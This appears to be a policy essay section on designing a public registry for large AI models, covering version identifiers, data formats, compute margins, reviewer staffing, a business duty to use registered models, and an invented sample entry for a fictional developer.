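A registry entry is of little use if readers cannot tell which model it describes. Each version needs its own identifier, and the developer should have to issue a new one whenever it changes the model's parameters. A product name is not enough, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming the chatbot, or send easy and hard questions to different models.

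If each registered version had an identifier, a hospital's contract could require its supplier to use a specific version and give 30 days' notice of any change. If the software also recorded the identifier with each answer, a doctor reporting dangerous advice could cite the version that gave it, even if the developer had since replaced that version. Products in China already display such an identifier, but New York's incident reports do not have to name the model.

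Entries also need a common format that software can read. Wan and colleagues took a year to produce the 2025 index, partly because they had to search for information about six companies that did not submit reports. They used AI agents but still reviewed every item themselves. The clinical trial registry's uniform fields, by contrast, let researchers check every entry with a program.

A registry should offer the public part of all its entries as a single download, with numbers, units and dates in fixed formats. The file also needs separate codes for "zero", "unknown", "not applicable" and "confidential". If it uses a blank for all four, readers can't tell a developer that ran no biological safety tests from one that ran them and withheld the results.

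### Margins, history and shared definitions

A compute figure should come with its method and margin of error. If one entry gives 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and another 1.2 × 10^25, each accurate to within 30%, an official cannot be sure which model used more. Without the margins, a journalist would reasonably report that the second model used a third more compute.

A model registry should keep old values visible after an update. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each entry, so researchers can see whether a sponsor changed a trial's main outcome after it began. In a model registry, the history might show that a developer lowered its compute estimate just before a threshold took effect, or dropped a safety test from its list. The agency should record the date and reason for each change.

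Countries define the same quantities differently, which makes their entries hard to compare. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments align their forms and recognise one another's registrations, so that a developer could file once for several countries. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, proposes a similar arrangement for safety tests, with each country's AI safety institute evaluating models by international standards and accepting the others' results. Park is sceptical of rules for general-purpose models as a category and would regulate AI mainly by its use, but countries could share measurements under either approach.

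Agreement on definitions could take years. In the meantime, developers could report their compute on separate lines for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data. The EU could sum all three lines, and California could sum the first two. A country that later decided to count something else, such as the training of teacher models, would need developers to report only one more line.

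### Staff and triggers

Even with good entries, an agency needs staff who can interpret them, though it need not have many. Suppose a registry has 200 existing models and receives 100 new ones in a year, which is plausible for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the late 2020s. If reviewing a new entry takes five working days and reviewing each half-yearly update to an existing one takes one day, the work comes to 900 days a year, or four to five full-time reviewers. Investigations would require more staff.

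Finding reviewers with the right skills is harder. They have to notice when a developer reports an implausible 80% utilisation, or uses the total parameter count where the formula needs the active one. McKernon and colleagues oppose handing the registry to a contractor, partly because they want the people who monitor AI to work closely with those who write the rules. A small country might do better to share reviewers with its neighbours.

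Staff also need to know how to act on what they read. Guha and colleagues argued that registration is most useful when it informs a particular decision, so a registry law could specify an action for each important kind of entry. The table lists some possibilities.

| What the agency learns | What it does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The two compute methods differ by more than a factor of 1.86, too far for both to be within 30% | Asks the developer for its inputs | 14 days |
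| The developer's tests found that the model helps with pathogens or hacking | Asks a government laboratory to repeat the tests | 30 days |
| The developer plans to let anyone download the model | Asks for all safety test results | Before release |
| The developer missed a half-yearly check | Marks the public entry as out of date | 7 days |
| Three incident reports cite one identifier | Contacts the developer and warns business users | 2 days |

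None of these actions requires the agency to approve a model, so they would not turn the registry into a licensing system. They would also let a court or legislature see whether officials had acted on what they knew.

### Letting businesses use only registered models

The 2023 and 2024 registry proposals would both bar businesses from using unregistered models, which would give developers a commercial reason to file. Hadfield and colleagues would also remove developers from the registry for deceptive filings. McKernon and colleagues propose that businesses could check a model's registration either on the public search page or through a digital certificate, like those that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. American pharmacies have a comparable duty to check that a licensed practitioner prescribed a controlled drug before dispensing it.

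Businesses that did not check whether a model was registered would face fines in proportion to their size and how much they used the model. The duty to check would start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to give businesses time to learn about it. Large customers would probably ask their suppliers for a contractual guarantee that the model was registered or did not need to be.

The main weakness is that buyers cannot tell why a model is missing from the registry. Developers must register only models above the compute threshold, and buyers rarely know how much compute a supplier used. A law firm that found no entry for its chatbot would not know whether the developer had broken the law or the model was below the threshold. The registry could fix this by letting developers of smaller models file a one-line declaration that their models are below the threshold. A false declaration would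 be an offence by the developer, and the buyer would not be at fault.

Long supply chains would also lead to duplicated work if every business had to check the registry. A dentist's booking software, for example, might come from a small company that rents a model through a cloud provider, and thousands of small firms like these would repeat the same search. It would be simpler to place the duty on the first business that gets the model from its developer and let everyone else rely on that company's guarantee.

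Downloaded models may have no seller. If a foreign developer publishes a model and never registers it, every company that uses it would be in breach, however careful it was. The EU's chemicals law requires importers as well as manufacturers to register, and a model registry could similarly accept a registration from the first domestic company that offers the model. That company could work out the model's size from its files, but might have to list its training compute as "unknown".

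### A sample entry

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, lists what a registry should store among its unsolved questions. A reasonable test for including a fact is whether somebody could name a decision that depends on it. The entry below applies this test to an invented dense model from a developer called Example Labs, for a registry with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Field | Public page | Confidential file |
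|---|---|---|
| Identifier | XR-2027-0041, version 1.0 | A hash of the parameter files |
| Developer | Example Labs | Legal address, owners, 24-hour contact |
| Status | On sale since 1 March 2027; not downloadable | Used internally since December 2026 |
| Size | 100 to 500 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10^11, all active |
| Training compute | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Pre-training 2.4 × 10^25; reinforcement learning 2.0 × 10^24; private synthetic data 1.0 × 10^24 |
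| Method and margin | Parameter method, within 30% | Hardware method as a check: 10,000 H100s, 70 days, 40% utilisation, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Pre-training time | 1 to 3 months | 1 September to 10 November 2026; 16.8 million chip-hours |
| Training data | Types and main sources | 20 trillion tokens in pre-training and 1 trillion in reinforcement learning |
| Cloud provider | Not shown | Name and contract number |
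| Safety tests | Names of tests, dates, outside evaluator | Summary of results; hash of the full report |
| Incidents | Number of reports | The reports |
| History | Filed 15 February 2027; checked 15 August 2027 | Every earlier value, with reasons for changes |
| Exact figures | Due on 1 March 2029 | |

A hospital could confirm from the public page that its supplier's model is registered and up to date. A researcher could count models by size and see which had an outside evaluator. A rival would learn little it could not already guess, at least until the exact size, compute and training time became public two years after release.

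An official with the confidential file could do much more, starting by comparing the two estimates of pre-training compute. The separate compute lines add up to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rules and 2.6 × 10^25 under California's. An official who doubted the chip-hours could use the contract number to identify which cloud bill to request.

The full safety report is the most dangerous document to leak, so the registry would hold only a summary and a hash of it, and the developer would keep the report. If officials asked for the report after an accident, they could recalculate its hash and compare it with the registry's to see whether anyone had altered the report since filing. They would still depend on the developer to have kept a copy, so the law would need a penalty for losing it.
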